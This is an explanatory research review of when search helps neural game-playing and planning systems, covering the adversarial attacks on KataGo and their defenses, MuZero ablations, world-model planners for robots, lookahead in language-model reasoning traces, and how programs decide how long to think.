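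Occasionally search made the choice worse. In one position with a winning pawn move, the policy gave that move a slightly higher probability, but the value function gave a better score to a king move that only drew. With up to 1,600 simulations, the search followed the value function and chose the king move. It switched to the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. In another position, where the policy and the value function both favored a drawing move, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find the win.

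Search can be slow to help when the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) point out that even strong programs that search struggle with some puzzles, most of which humans can solve, partly because the positions are unlike those in training. They trained a team of AlphaZero players within a single network, rewarding most of the players for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates. The team solved more of these puzzles than the original AlphaZero, because one player often found a solution that another had missed.

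## Does search protect against positions chosen to fool the network?

A small search removed nearly all of Leela's mistakes in simple endgames, but nobody had picked those endgames to exploit the network. An opponent who knows which positions a network misjudges can steer every game toward them. The best evidence on whether search helps against such an opponent comes from Go, where a program that otherwise plays like a novice learned to beat one of the strongest programs in the world.

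KataGo is a strong, open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers measure its search in visits, the number of times it goes down the tree before choosing a move. One visit means no search. Without search, the strongest network available in mid-2022 played like a weak professional, and with about 128 visits or more it played better than any human.

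### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other networks to beat this one. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The training worked like this:

1. An attacker with a random network plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. On its own turns, the attacker runs a tree search. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy.
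3. The attacker's network learns only from the attacker's own turns, so it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to one that searches more.

The first successful attacker exploited the way games end. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker left a few stones in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo's network passed as if it had won, the attacker passed too, and under the rules in use KataGo got no points for those areas because of the stray stones. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against the network alone, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

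A small amount of search stopped the attack. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32 or more. Another attacker, which used more compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly, won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

### Circular groups

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, which decides the game.

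KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game the attacker began to surround the loop at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it just before move 189. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move.

The loop itself seems to cause the error. When Wang and colleagues broke the loop by changing the color of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same.

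The attacker is otherwise a poor player, ranking at about the level of a novice in more than 2,300 games on a public server. People can learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without help from a computer. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

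### Win rates with more search

The table shows how the circle attacker did against the 2022 network, without the ban on early passing. The attacker always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already far stronger than any human, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The extra search helped, but much less than it usually does. By the Elo formula, the attacker's lead fell from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to about 160 at 10 million, so KataGo gained roughly 460 points from 2,400 times as much search. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 times as much search adds more than 800 points in games between KataGo networks. The comparison is rough because 50 games leave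 a wide margin of error.

The attacker's falling win rate does not prove that KataGo judges the loops better, because the attacker predicts KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy alone, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. They took the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and checked whether a longer search would rank a winning move first.

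| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search improves KataGo's choices in these positions, but the positions came from games against an earlier attacker, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against up to 131,072, and its traps started more moves before the capture. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the games where KataGo searched less. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search each one with a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

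### Why more search helps so slowly

In a loop position, KataGo's value function rates almost every continuation as winning for KataGo, so the search gets little guidance from the network toward the attacker's real threat. To detect the threat, the search has to reach a position where the danger is obvious enough for the network to evaluate correctly, which may be just before the capture.

Suppose the capture takes four moves by the attacker, and the search gives each of them 5% of the visits at that point in the tree. Even if KataGo always replies as expected, only one visit in 160,000 will follow the whole line. If the capture takes eight such moves, only about one in 26 billion will. Real searches do better than this, because a few bad results draw more visits to the line, but the example shows how a slightly longer trap can defeat a much larger search.

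Finding the capture once is also not enough, because the search averages the results of all its visits to a move. If 1,000 visits returned a 99% chance of winning and ten later visits returned zero, the average would still be 98%.

The passing trick failed so quickly because the search did not rely on the network's evaluation. After two passes the game is over, and the program gets the result from the rules. If every line in a search ends this way, the network's errors cannot affect its result. Exact solvers work this way, and Husna and Müller (2025) used one to check KataGo's answers to endgame puzzles. But in the middle of a Go game, a player has around 200 legal moves, so searching every line four plies deep means checking about 1.6 billion positions, few of which end the game.

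### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, its newest network, playing without search, beat the original circle attacker in 94.1% of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network when that network used 4,096 visits. When the network used 100,000 visits, the attacker won 7 of 40 games.

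In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. For one of these, they trained the 2022 network over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to resist the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the improved KataGo. The table gives the win rates of circle attackers trained specifically against each program.

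| Defended program | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| 2022 network after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

The May 2024 network's extra training partly worked, despite the higher win rates against it. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attacks on the December network, and the attacker that had won 65% of games then won 3% against the May network. The higher win rates came from a new attacker, which makes larger, longer loops. Tseng and colleagues adapted it from an older attacker, with further training that took less than 1% of the computation used to train the network it beat.

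After the nine rounds of training, KataGo rarely lost to the earlier attackers with a moderate amount of search. But the training also weakened its ordinary play, and it lost about two-thirds of its games against the 2022 network at equal visits. Search protected it well against one new attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, but not against the attacker in the table.

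The remaining defense used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local way to judge whether a group is safe that would fail on large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer entirely by self-play. Its layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, yet a circle attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

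They also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve loops. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it could normally recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did less well against large searches than the circle attackers did. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, a KataGo developer explains that the network's predictions ignore this rule in these positions. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged loop.

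The developer thinks loops are hard to defend against because they come in so many forms. They differ in size, in the safety of the group inside, and in how many empty points each group has left, and an attacker needs to find only one form that the network still gets wrong. Self-play explores ordinary fights between groups thoroughly but rarely produces loops, and what the network learns from those fights does not carry over well enough to loops.

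### Does the weakness remain?

No published attack seems to have targeted a KataGo network released after May 2024, and the networks have changed a good deal since then, so it is unclear how vulnerable the current ones are. According to KataGo's training site, the project began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer.

The change may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was significantly harder for the circle attacker to beat. But Tseng and colleagues note that this design still misjudges some loops, and their own transformer lost most of its games. Without evidence that a newly trained attacker fails, it seems likely that the weakness remains in some form.

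### Is intuition or lookahead to blame?

The error originates in the network's learned intuition, which misjudges the loops. Without search, the network loses every game to an opponent of novice strength. These results show that a policy can play at a professional level on average and still make errors that an opponent can bring about every time. They do not measure how often KataGo goes wrong in ordinary games, where loops are rare.

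Lookahead guided by the same network protects only partly. It exposes short traps and lowers the attackers' win rates, but it inherits many of the network's errors. Against the original attack, better intuition helped far more than extra lookahead. The 2022 network won only 28% of games with 10 million visits, while the May 2023 network won 94.1% with no lookahead. The later network was also larger and had more training of every kind, so training on loop positions may not explain the whole difference. The improvement did not last once attackers could train against the new network.

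People seem to avoid the trap without searching as much as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues report that even amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the loop before the loop runs out of empty points. Human players judge whether a loop is in danger the same way they judge any other shape, so a short calculation is enough.

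## Do the findings hold outside board games?

Outside board games, a planner often has no exact rules. A robot pushing a cup usually has to learn from experience how the cup will move, and a language model that plans in words has to keep track of imagined situations in its own text. Lookahead then depends on learned predictions, which can be wrong in a new situation, just as a policy can.

The results are mixed. When the layout or the goal changed, planning helped a lot if the model's predictions were still accurate, and much less if they were not. In language models, written lookahead sometimes has little effect on the final choice.

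### Removing search from MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind program, uses Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero but learns its own model of the game or task. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues examined what this search contributes in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). MuZero searches to produce the targets its policy learns from, to choose actions while it gathers training experience, and to choose actions after training.

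The researchers switched off these uses in different combinations on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three tasks in which a simulated body had to swing, run or stand. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

| What the program used search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
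| Producing learning targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

The version in the fourth row planned throughout its training but then acted from its policy alone, and it still scored about 90%. The policy had therefore learned most of what search provided. Search after training was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing a jointed pendulum upright. It helped only slightly in Sokoban, even though that game seems to demand planning. The large gains from search in chess and Go may therefore be unusual.

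Extra search did not help much either. Most of the agents normally used 50 simulations per action. With 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than usual, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over long sequences. With an exact simulator instead of the learned model, search raised scores only about 2 points above their usual level.

In Sokoban, a simpler search played far worse than the policy alone. This five-step breadth-first search tries each of the five possible actions once and picks the one with the highest value. By contrast, AlphaZero and Leela play better chess when they choose moves in a similar way. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that MuZero's value function is least accurate after actions that its policy rarely takes, so a search that tries every action is likely to pick one whose value the function overestimates.

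In a test of generalization, Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played new ones, some of a different type. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per action, but beyond that scores dropped sharply. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores leveled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new type of maze. At 3,125 simulations, scores fell even with the simulator, because the search still relied on a faulty policy and value function.

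Hamrick and colleagues argue that if the policy and value function fail in a new setting, a search has nothing reliable to guide it, but if they work there, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. This dilemma leaves out cases where the policy is mostly right. In Leela's endgames, for example, a small search removed nearly all of the policy's few mistakes. The dilemma better describes cases like the circular groups in Go, where the network's outputs are badly wrong.

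### Planning in new mazes and for a new goal

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable view of planning in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They compared five search-free methods with a planner called PLDM on simple navigation tasks, which involved moving a point to a goal. All six learned from recorded movements, with no indication of which were good.

PLDM learns an internal description of the scene and predicts how each action will change it. To choose an action, it samples many sequences of actions and looks for one with a low cost:

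cost = sum over the planned steps of ‖z_goal − ẑ‖.

Here ẑ is the predicted description of the scene after a step, z_goal is the description of the goal, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The planner carries out the first action and then plans again.

With plenty of good data from one familiar pair of rooms, the planner was the worst of the six, reaching the goal in 80% of trials, while the policies reached it in 86% to 100%. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) also found that policies did well in familiar environments. They trained a small network to choose an action from the current view, the goal and the number of steps left. Over 200 trials on each of four tasks, it succeeded 84% to 100% of the time, compared with 67% to 84% for a planner that tried 9,000 action sequences for each plan.

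That comparison does not isolate the effect of search, however. The planner carried out 25 actions before observing the scene again, so it made only two plans in a 50-step trial, while the policy observed the scene before every action. The policy also did worse at pushing a T-shaped block when the goal was further away, succeeding 94% of the time for goals 5 steps away but 70% of the time for goals 50 steps away.

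Sobal and colleagues then made the task less familiar. In one experiment, the test required the agent to go through the door between the rooms, but none of the recorded movements did. The success rates of four policies fell to between 8% and 26%, and the planner's fell to 34%. The fifth policy, HILP, still reached the goal every time. HILP learns a representation of the scene in which distance corresponds to the number of steps between two places, and a policy that can move in any direction within that representation. A policy can therefore combine pieces of experience into a new route without search, if its training gives it a suitable representation of the problem.

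HILP lost this advantage in new mazes. All six methods learned from random movements in 5 to 40 mazes, and the researchers then tested them in mazes with different walls. Only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on five mazes. The policies, including HILP, did worse the more the new mazes differed from the old ones. Every method reached 100% when it trained and was tested on a single maze, so the policies were able to learn the task itself.

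The planner also adapted better to a new goal, escaping from a pursuer. The researchers only had to reverse the sign of the planner's objective so that it sought distance instead of closeness. HILP could also run in the opposite direction, but it was caught more often. The other policies could not attempt the task because they only accept a goal to reach.

One likely reason planning helped in these mazes but hardly at all in Minipacman is that MuZero's search relied on a value function learned from a few mazes, while PLDM only measured the distance to the goal. PLDM's model also had less to relearn, because a point moves and hits walls in the same way in every maze. A model can learn this from random movements, but they give a policy few good examples to imitate. With better examples, the policies' performance might have dropped less in new mazes. The tasks were also very simple, and Sobal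 and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to physical robots.

### When a planner misreads the scene

The same planner did poorly when only the scene's appearance changed. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested PLDM and two similar planners, LeWM and DINO-WM, on pushing a T-shaped block into place. The table shows how often they succeeded after a single change.

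| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Color of the pusher | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Color of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Color of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Size of the pusher | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

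When the background color changed, the success rates of PLDM and LeWM fell from about half of trials to 6%, even though the color has no effect on how the block moves or which actions are right. The models probably represented the scene incorrectly before they began to plan, and looking further ahead from an incorrect starting point does not correct the error. This problem hardly arises in a board game, because the program receives the exact position.

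The table's starting figures differ from those in the study's main comparison, where the three planners scored 94%, 78% and 92% on the same task, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Maes and colleagues also did not test a search-free policy under these changes, so the table doesn't show whether one would have performed better.

When the physics changes, a planner's model makes wrong predictions even if it represents the scene correctly. *AdaJEPA* (2026) studies planners that keep learning during use. It reports that in a maze task, a planner with a fixed model failed after such a change, but one that updated its model from what it observed during the task recovered. Lookahead can adapt a plan to new physics only if the planner learns the new physics.

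### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

In at least one comparison on real robots, a planner did much better than a policy. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model on video and used it to plan a robot arm's movements. The paper tested this planner in two labs that were new to the model, alongside Octo, a policy that chooses actions directly. Each lab ran 10 trials of every task. On two versions of a pick-and-place task, the planner succeeded in 80% and 65% of trials, and Octo in 15% and 10%. The two systems also learned in different ways, so planning may account for only part of this gap.

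Policies themselves have become much better at handling unfamiliar conditions. The table shows success rates from *Faster-WAM* (2026) for two generations of a robot policy, π0 and π0.5, on a simulated benchmark that changes one aspect of the scene at a time.

| What changed | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| Sensor | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| Objects | 68.9% | 85.7% |
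| Instructions | 58.8% | 85.6% |
| Camera | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| Robot | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Overall | 53.6% | 85.7% |

The older policy worked fairly well under new lighting but almost always failed when the robot or camera changed. The newer policy succeeded in about three-quarters of those trials. Neither policy plans by comparing imagined futures, so lookahead cannot explain the improvement.

Learning to predict the future can also help a policy that does not plan. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of training robot policies to predict what would happen next as well as what to do. All four improved success on long tasks under randomized conditions, by 1.3% to 3.7%. *MV-WAM* (2026) cites an earlier study, Fast-WAM, which found that such prediction helps mainly by improving what the network learns in training, and less by letting it imagine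 the future when it acts. Hamrick and colleagues had found much the same for MuZero's search.

Few robot studies compare the same system with and without lookahead, but *World Action Planner* (2026) describes such a comparison. A language model proposes actions, and the robot either carries them out directly or first predicts their results and searches for better ones. Both versions generate proposals in the same way, so the researchers attribute their planner's gains to prediction and search.

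### Is written reasoning lookahead?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a forward pass maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token, so in this sense everything the model writes is policy output. Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes, so the model can do more computation on a hard problem than a single pass allows.

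A trace can also contain lookahead. A model that writes "if I play here, they block there, and then I have two threats" is generating possible future situations at decision time. But nothing checks the imagined position against the rules, and no fixed procedure like minimax carries its value back to the first move. The model may describe the bad consequences of a move and then play it anyway. A trace works as lookahead only to the extent that the imagined consequences affect the choice.

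Success rates on planning problems are not enough to settle whether the findings hold outside board games. One common test replaces the familiar names in a problem with meaningless words but keeps its rules and solution the same. A system that works only from the rules should do equally well on both versions. A drop in success suggests the model relied on familiar wording, but it could also mean the model lost track of what the new words stood for. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* that studies based on success alone have reached conflicting conclusions, which depend heavily on the task and the prompt. They therefore examined the models' reasoning traces.

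### Search trees in reasoning traces

Chen and colleagues had 27 language models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study human planning. They chose it partly because the models' training data probably contains much less about it than about chess or Go. Every pair of models played four games. The researchers had access to the full reasoning of fourteen models, which gave them 9,696 traces from 1,092 games.

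Another language model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a search tree by listing the moves considered, the replies expected to each, and so on. To check the results, a person did the same for 140 traces. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by a single move.

The models mostly looked only a short way ahead. The average depth of their deepest lines ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. The earlier estimate for people was four to six, but it came from their moves rather than from written reasoning, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

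Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B was run at two levels of reasoning effort, and it built larger search trees and won more games at the higher level. The benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did not win more often.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees influenced the moves. They scored positions with a formula that counts features such as three pieces in a row, and calculated the value of each position in a tree as

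V = (1 − γ) · h + γ · (best value among the positions that follow).

Here h is the position's own score, and "best" means the highest value on the language model's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. At the end of a branch, V is h. γ sets how much the deeper positions count. At γ = 0, a move's value depends only on the score of the position right after it, and at γ = 1 the rule becomes minimax.

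In the chess example with the trapped queen, move A is worth 0.80 at a glance but 0.10 after Black's best reply, while move B is worth 0.58 at a glance and 0.55 after the reply. With γ = 0, White plays A, which takes the pawn but loses the queen. White switches to B only when γ is above about 0.33.

For all 13 models with enough data, predictions that ignored the deeper positions matched the models' moves better than minimax did. When the two predictions differed and one was right, the shallow one was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula, the best-fitting γ was exactly zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so the deeper positions may have had some influence in a few models. A γ of 0.44 would be enough to avoid the queen trap.

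### Cutting the lookahead out of a trace

A model might also write its reasoning after it has in effect settled on a move. To test whether the reasoning affected the choice, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and had each model choose again. Each model received the edited trace as its own reasoning and had to answer without adding to it.

| What the researchers deleted | Moves that changed, in the three models |
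|---|---|
| The statement of the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| The decision and the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

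The reasoning did affect the choice, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led the model to choose a different move. But paragraphs about first moves were almost enough to restore the original choice, and paragraphs about the opponent's replies added very little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead without acting on it.

The deletion test may overstate this. A paragraph that mentions only the first move can still contain a verdict, such as "this wins by force," that the model reached by looking deeper, so the test can delete the lookahead but keep its result. The fitted values of γ do not have this problem and support the same overall conclusion for most models, so it is still plausible.

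Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might ignore its own lookahead. It may be unable to combine values scattered across a long text, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring the lookahead may also be reasonable if the model often mispredicts positions several moves ahead.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends, because it comes from one game and from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues could not analyze the leading companies' models in the tournament because those models provided only summaries of their reasoning.

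### How training shapes chess reasoning

Whether a model's reasoning matches its move depends partly on its training data. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a small language model on chess, first with examples of one kind and then by trial and error, with rewards for good answers.

| Examples in the first stage | Strength after practice | Did the reasoning match the move? |
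|---|---|---|
| The best move only | Strong | Often not |
| The best line of 4 to 6 plies, with its effect on the evaluation | Similar | Mostly |
| A tree search written out in sentences | Weaker | Not the main comparison |

The model that had learned single best moves kept improving with practice, even as its written reasoning matched its moves less and less. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think it may have already chosen a move before writing a justification for it. If so, its strength came mostly from learned intuition, and the reasoning was closer to commentary. The model that had learned whole lines practiced more steadily and did better on kinds of questions it had not practiced, which suggests that learning what follows from a move carries over better than learning the move alone.

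Trying to teach the model lookahead with written-out searches made it worse. The sentences were repetitive, and in a separate test a small model learned to predict 71% of the tokens almost perfectly. Most of the training therefore went into stock phrases instead of the moves and evaluations.

The best model, which had studied both single moves and whole lines, still played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. The researchers suspect this was because its training had concentrated on middlegames and endgames, leaving it weak in the opening. Reasoning in words did not make up for its unfamiliarity with opening positions.

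### What AI proofs show about intuition

In 2026, AI systems solved a series of open problems in mathematics. Because the problems were open, the systems could not have learned the answers in training. The proofs are strong evidence that learned systems can deal with new problems and do more than repeat familiar patterns.

Results from systems that reason at length are weaker evidence about intuition alone. Such a system can try an approach, notice that it fails and start again. If a computer also checks each step, the system can discard wrong attempts however convincing they seemed. Success under these conditions is as little evidence of what the system could do without that reasoning or checking as AlphaZero's wins with search are of the strength of its policy. A proof checker also provides something most planners lack outside board games, a verdict that does not depend on the network's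 own judgment. The rules provide the same kind of verdict at the end of a Go game.

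## When is lookahead worth its cost, and can a system tell?

A player that can either judge a position at a glance or look ahead has to decide when to do each. Lookahead takes time, which is wasted if the player ends up making the same move. To use lookahead only where it helps, the player needs some way to recognize those positions, which is hardest when it is confident in a wrong first impression.

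### The value of computation

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trace the standard answer to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. In 1991 they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing:

value of computation = E[U(choice after thinking) − U(choice before thinking)] − cost.

Here U is a move's value as it appears after thinking, and E is the average over what thinking might reveal.

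Suppose a player prefers move A, which seems to give a 0.60 chance of winning. Looking ahead would show that the chance is either 0.80 or 0.40, with equal probability. The player already knows the chance of winning with the alternative, B. Looking ahead uses clock time, which lowers the chance of winning by 0.02.

| | B is worth 0.55 | B is worth 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result without thinking | 0.60 | 0.60 |
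| If A turns out to be worth 0.80 | Play A: 0.80 | Play A: 0.80 |
| If A turns out to be worth 0.40 | Play B: 0.55 | Play A: 0.40 |
| Expected result with thinking, before its cost | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| Value of computation | 0.055 | −0.02 |

The player is equally unsure about A in both cases, but thinking is worthwhile only when it could change the choice. If the player had so little time left that thinking carried a penalty of 0.10, it would not be worthwhile in the first case either.

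This calculation works only if the player knows that A might be worth as little as 0.40. In the earlier example with the trapped queen, the policy and the value function both favored taking the pawn. A player who trusted those estimates would see no benefit in looking ahead, although searching two plies would have raised the chance of winning from 0.10 to 0.55.

### How players spend their time in online chess

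Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people think longer where thinking helps more. They used 12.5 million games played on Lichess in 2019, with 11 different time limits. For each position between the 15th and 75th ply, they estimated the benefit of thinking like this:

1. Stockfish chose a move after looking one ply ahead, as a stand-in for a choice made without thinking.
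2. Stockfish then searched to a depth of 15 to find the best move and to evaluate both moves.
3. The researchers converted the evaluations into chances of winning, using the results of real games.
4. The benefit was the difference between the two moves.

In one position, the shallow search took a pawn with the queen, which left Black's king open to a rook sacrifice and a forced mate. The deeper search avoided this by offering to trade queens. In another position, both searches chose the same rook capture, so the deeper search had no benefit.

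Under all 11 time limits, players thought longer when the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Each increase is nearly half the time a player would have per move (1.5 or 15 seconds) if they divided the clock evenly over 40 moves. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit more closely, but the difference was modest.

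Players cannot know the benefit before they think, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They modeled the value of each of five candidate moves as a normal distribution centered on the shallow evaluation. This measure predicted thinking time better. It also helps explain why people think in positions where their first choice is right, since they may have good reason to check it. But the researchers set the amount of uncertainty from the gap between the shallow and deep evaluations, so the result does not show that players could estimate that amount before thinking.

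They also measured how much using time reduced a player's chance of winning, based on how often players with a given position and amount of time went on to win. Using a few seconds reduced the chance only a little when plenty of time remained, but much more when the clock was low. A player who weighed this loss correctly against the benefit of thinking would spend more time as the benefit grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and people's thinking times followed this pattern. People departed from the ideal in moving slowest with an intermediate amount of time left, perhaps because they had prepared their openings.

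People generally take longer over difficult choices, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. The results are also averages over 519 million moves, so although people seem to have some sense of when thinking will help, they could still often move instantly into a trap.

### Programs that adapt their search

AlphaZero and similar programs normally spend the same number of simulations on every move. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Stop* that this wastes much computation in Go. In more than 62% of positions on the full-size board, a search of 6,400 simulations never improved on the move chosen after the first simulation. On average, 692 simulations would have been enough.

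One game-playing program used trained networks to predict whether more search would lead to a better move, and stopped searching when this seemed very unlikely. In NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids captures, it ran 2.5 times as fast as the original program and won about as often. When both programs used the same number of simulations on average, it won 61% of games against the original.

The networks predicted more than 92% of cases correctly, as judged by the program's own longer search. If the longer search is also wrong, as KataGo's often was about circular groups, stopping early still counts as a success. Lan and colleagues also warn that a single wrong decision to stop can lose a game, so their program stops only when its confidence is very high.

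Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used predictions of human thinking time to decide how much their chess program, Allie, should search. Allie learned from 91 million blitz games to predict a player's next move, how long the player would think about it, and the result of the game. Its predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. Allie sets its number of simulations in proportion to the predicted time.

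The researchers tested several versions against people on Lichess. Two versions with search used the same average amount of computation.

| Version of Allie | Performance rating against players rated about 2500 | Average difference from opponents' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,136 | 127 |
| 50 simulations on every move | 2,318 | 80 |
| 50 simulations on average, adapted to the position | 2,528 | 49 |

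Against the strongest players, redistributing the same amount of search gained 210 points. The version without search was weakened by picking its moves at random according to their probabilities. A version that always played the most probable move reached 2,260. Allie also copied human habits imperfectly, and some opponents complained that it thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move.

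Muppidi and colleagues studied games such as Pac-Man and Tetris, which, unlike chess, keep moving while the player thinks. Each search their program runs lasts one to four frames of the game, and during that time its policy supplies moves in about two milliseconds each. A small additional network, the gate, learns from the results of play how long to search. Running the gate takes far less time than a search.

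| Game | Best fixed search time | Search time chosen by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, score | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, score | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, score | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Hex with a clock, expected score | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Go with a clock, expected score | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In Tetris, the gate chose short searches on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement works, and longer ones on crowded boards. In Pac-Man, it searched least when a ghost was close. Both mistakes and delays are most dangerous then, so the gate had learned to account for the time a search takes as well as its benefit.

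Similar methods now exist for language models that search over lines of reasoning. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) describes one that explores fewer branches when its uncertainty about the candidate steps is low.

### Moving search into training

A program can also reduce its need for search by learning from the searches it has already done. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* calls this expert iteration, and AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of it. Each round has four steps:

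1. A network, called the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions.
2. A tree search, called the expert, chooses moves in those positions.
3. The apprentice trains to reproduce the expert's choices.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger.

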